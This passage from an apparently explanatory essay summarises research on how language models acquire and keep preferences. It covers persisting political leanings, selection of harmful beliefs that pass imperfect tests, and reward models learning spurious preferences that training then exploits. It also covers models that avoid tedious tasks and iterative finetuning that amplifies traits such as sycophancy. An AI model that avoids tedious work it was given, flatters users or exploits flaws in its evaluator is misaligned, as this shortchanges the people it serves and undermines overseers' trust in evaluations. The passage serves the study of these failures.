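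The order of training can also have lasting effects. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a model different political leanings by training them on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, in various proportions, and then tried to remove those leanings. Training the copies to imitate a roughly balanced set of answers removed the leanings from all of them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, left them close to their original leanings when the data was balanced. With some sequences of methods that included reinforcement learning, no mixture of answers in the last stage could make the most partisan copies neutral. Because Liu and colleagues created the leanings deliberately, the study is evidence that preferences can persist and depend on training history,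 but not that they arise by accident.

Chance may matter more when developers choose among many models. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of models whose "beliefs" each had a test score and a true value. If the correlation between the two is ρ, the initial share of beliefs that are harmful but do well on the test is

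1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

which is about 10% when ρ = 0.8. Models with better scores left more copies in the next generation. Even with a correlation that high, the harmful beliefs that became fixed varied from run to run. They became much less common only when the evaluators improved and the tests kept changing. The simulation shows how selection by imperfect tests could produce accidents, but it contains no real language models.

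Comparisons between real models suggest the opposite. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, estimated how strongly different language models favour various outcomes and found that larger models' preferences were more alike. They suspect this is because the models learn from similar text.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten providers and made them start work on whatever task they chose. Across types of question, the median correlation between two models' preferences was about 0.79. The models tended to choose explaining concepts and avoid making ethical judgements. Agreement about occupational tasks was weaker, at 0.5 to 0.6, with technical services at the top and real estate at the bottom. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative.

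Wang and colleagues argue that developers didn't train for many of these preferences, and that an aversion to tedium even works against developers' interests, since customers want AI to do tedious work. If so, the preferences are unintended, but many models share them, so they don't look like accidents of a single training run. Even choices that look arbitrary can be predictable. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reports that training often concentrates models' answers on a few favourites when they have to pick something at random, and that data from one family of models can predict the favourites of another.

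But the 20 similar models didn't develop independently. They learned from overlapping text, and developers increasingly train models on other models' outputs. Their shared preferences could come from a single source, just as the finches may have inherited an interest in white dots from one ancestor. If people had written different things on the internet, the models might all share some other set of preferences.

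The agreement also has limits. When Wang and colleagues gave the models tools and free time, some drew mathematical patterns while another read astronomy news. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' rankings of 15 countries on six traits changed with the setting in which people used the models, but their overall rankings of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable. A preference that changes with the setting is less likely to be a final goal.

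### Models and judges that train together

The goblin case lacked one step, a change in the judge's preferences. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering* how a judge can acquire a new preference. They built a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". Evaluators chose those answers for their quality, but a reward model trained on their choices also learned to favour the word. When two answers had similar content, it scored the one with the word higher 77% of the time. Further training then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%. When the word was no longer correlated with quality, its use didn't increase.

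This closely resembles the start of Fisher's story, in which hens come to prefer long tails because long-tailed cocks survive better. It differs from the rest of the story because the reward model stayed fixed while the language model learned to score well on it.

Other researchers update both the model and its evaluator. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), a model and an evaluator that writes scoring criteria take turns learning from each other's latest outputs. The updated evaluator improved the model's results on all four benchmarks, while an evaluator that kept training on old answers could get worse. *EvoRubrics* (2026) and *EvoLM* (2026) also train a model together with a generator of criteria, but a separate judge applies the criteria, and in EvoLM that judge never changes. A fixed judge probably limits how far the other two can drift, much as natural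 selection pulls tails back towards the best length for survival. These projects aimed to improve performance, though, and their measurements could have missed a preference for something useless that the model and evaluator shared.

A single network that both writes and judges matches Fisher's genetic correlation more closely. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, trained a small model to write programs, repair faulty ones and pick the better of two. After five rounds, its outputs had moved about 34 times as far from the original model's as the outputs of a version trained only to write programs. By the sixth round it solved 70% of its training problems, but its score on an unfamiliar set had fallen from 79.6% to 77.4%.

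The drift was large and brought no benefit, but it wasn't a runaway, because the reward in both versions came from running the programs and never depended on the model's judgements. Most of the additional training was also in repairing programs rather than judging them, and Batjargal and Tomuro used only one seed.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, came closer to producing a runaway. They gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then trained each generation on its predecessor's outputs. When each generation started from the original model and was trained only to imitate those outputs, the trait usually faded or stayed the same. In one set of 270 trials that used documents instead of conversations, it grew in only 12. Growth was often due to chance. When they repeated one case of increasing optimism with ten new seeds,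 the increase never recurred. This suggests that reusing outputs helped OpenAI's goblins persist, but that the reward did more to multiply them.

Traits grew much more reliably under DPO when each round continued from the previous model. Training always treated the latest model's answers as better than the original model's, as if users' tastes changed along with the model. This is a relative preference like those in Lande's model, with a standard that moves as the trait does. In some runs the trait reached an extreme, and the answers often shrank to short, repetitive sentences. When Roe and colleagues restarted each round from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. However, they built the moving standard into the procedure and didn't test whether real users' tastes would follow a model.
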